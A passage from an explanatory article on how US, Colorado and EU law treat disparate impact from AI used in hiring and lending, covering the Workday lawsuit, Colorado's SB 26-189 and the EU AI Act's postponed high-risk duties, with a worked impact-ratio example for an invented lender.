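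Workday argued that it wasn't the applicants' prospective employer and so couldn't be liable under employment law. In July 2024, Judge Lin accepted that Workday might be the employers' agent. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that the employers had plausibly handed over their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. The ruling relied heavily on how much Workday's software could decide on its own. By the same reasoning, a vendor that lets its product decide more takes on more legal risk.

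There are good reasons to hold a vendor responsible. It can see results across many employers and correct a fault for all of them at once, while each employer sees only its own applicants and usually can't change the model. But the employer may choose the cut-off or add its own screening questions, and the vendor can't fairly be held responsible for a disparity those choices cause. Workday says its tools don't make hiring decisions, so the court will have to look at what customers let the software do.

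Later rulings have mostly favoured the plaintiffs. In May 2025, Lin provisionally let the age claim proceed on behalf of a nationwide group of applicants. In January 2026, Workday argued that the age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere had taken that view, according to the trade publication HR Dive, but this case continued.

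On 22 June 2026, Lin ruled that California's discrimination law could apply to people outside the state who sought jobs elsewhere, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also declined to dismiss a claim that the software screens out disabled people through signs such as employment gaps. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it.

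Workday denies the allegations and says its technology evaluates only qualifications, not protected traits. That would be a good answer to a disparate-treatment claim, but it doesn't answer a disparate-impact claim, because an employment gap can be treated as evidence about someone's qualifications and also reveal an illness.

Mills reports that on 10 November Workday asked the court to break up the group bringing age claims, which now has more than 15,000 members, and that the hearing is set for 9 March 2027. If the court agrees, the members would have to pursue their claims separately, as the Meta workers must in arbitration. The court has not yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

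### Colorado's change of course

Colorado's 2024 AI act would have gone beyond liability for past harm by requiring developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful effects that nobody intended. When Governor Jared Polis signed the act, he objected that it regulated results regardless of intent and urged legislators to revise it.

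Businesses complained about the cost, and in 2025 legislators postponed the start date. That December, a presidential executive order criticised the act, suggesting that it might force AI models to produce false results to avoid disparities. In May 2026, before the duty had applied, Colorado replaced the act with SB 26-189.

From January 2027, firms in Colorado will instead have to tell people when AI is involved in important decisions, explain unfavourable results, let people correct wrong data and offer human review. The applicant whose second job the agent missed could then find out that AI was involved and why she was rejected, correct her recorded income and have a person reconsider the decision.

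These rights would do much less about the gap between groups. If one in ten rejected applicants asked for a review and half of those succeeded, the invented lender would approve 20 more people from group A and 29 more from group B. Its impact ratio would rise only from 0.70 to 0.72:

(420 + 29) / (600 + 20) = 0.72

Colorado's new law is easier to comply with than the old one, because it is easier for a lender to check whether it sent a notice than whether it took reasonable care. But the new law relies on applicants to spot mistakes, which they often can't do. The state's other discrimination laws still apply.

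### The European Union's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act places more of the work on firms. It treats credit scoring, recruitment and the pricing of life and health insurance as high-risk uses. The company that develops such a system must examine its data for possible biases and take steps to prevent and reduce them. It must also document the system, build in logging and make human oversight possible. Before a lender uses AI to score people's credit, it must assess the effects on their fundamental rights.

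The act doesn't set a minimum impact ratio, so a lender could meet these duties and still have a ratio of 0.70. But the lender would have to look for the causes of the disparity, and its records would show a regulator what it had found.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, and according to reports, the duties will now apply to these uses from December 2027. The delay doesn't affect EU equality law, which already prohibits indirect discrimination by race or sex in access to goods and services. Indirect discrimination resembles disparate impact, and a firm can defend a neutral rule by showing it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

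### What the invented lender would have to do

The same personal loans and the same ratio of 0.70 would have different consequences in different places:

| Where the lender operates | Could the gap itself be unlawful? | What the lender has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Under US federal law, as the CFPB now reads it | Only if someone intended it | Avoid intentional proxies and give accurate reasons for rejections |
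| Massachusetts | Yes, if the lender can't justify it | Be ready to defend the model and explain why it didn't adopt the rent model |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Not under the new AI law alone | Also provide notice, explanation, correction and human review |
| European Union | Yes, if the lender can't justify it | Once the high-risk duties apply, examine the data for bias, keep records and ensure human oversight |

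The federal duties apply in Massachusetts and Colorado too. A national lender would find it awkward to use a fairer model in one state and the old one everywhere else. One commenter told the CFPB that banks' fair-lending programmes were unlikely to change much, because states and private plaintiffs could still bring disparate-impact claims. A lender that makes only car loans in a state with no such law has much less reason to keep testing.
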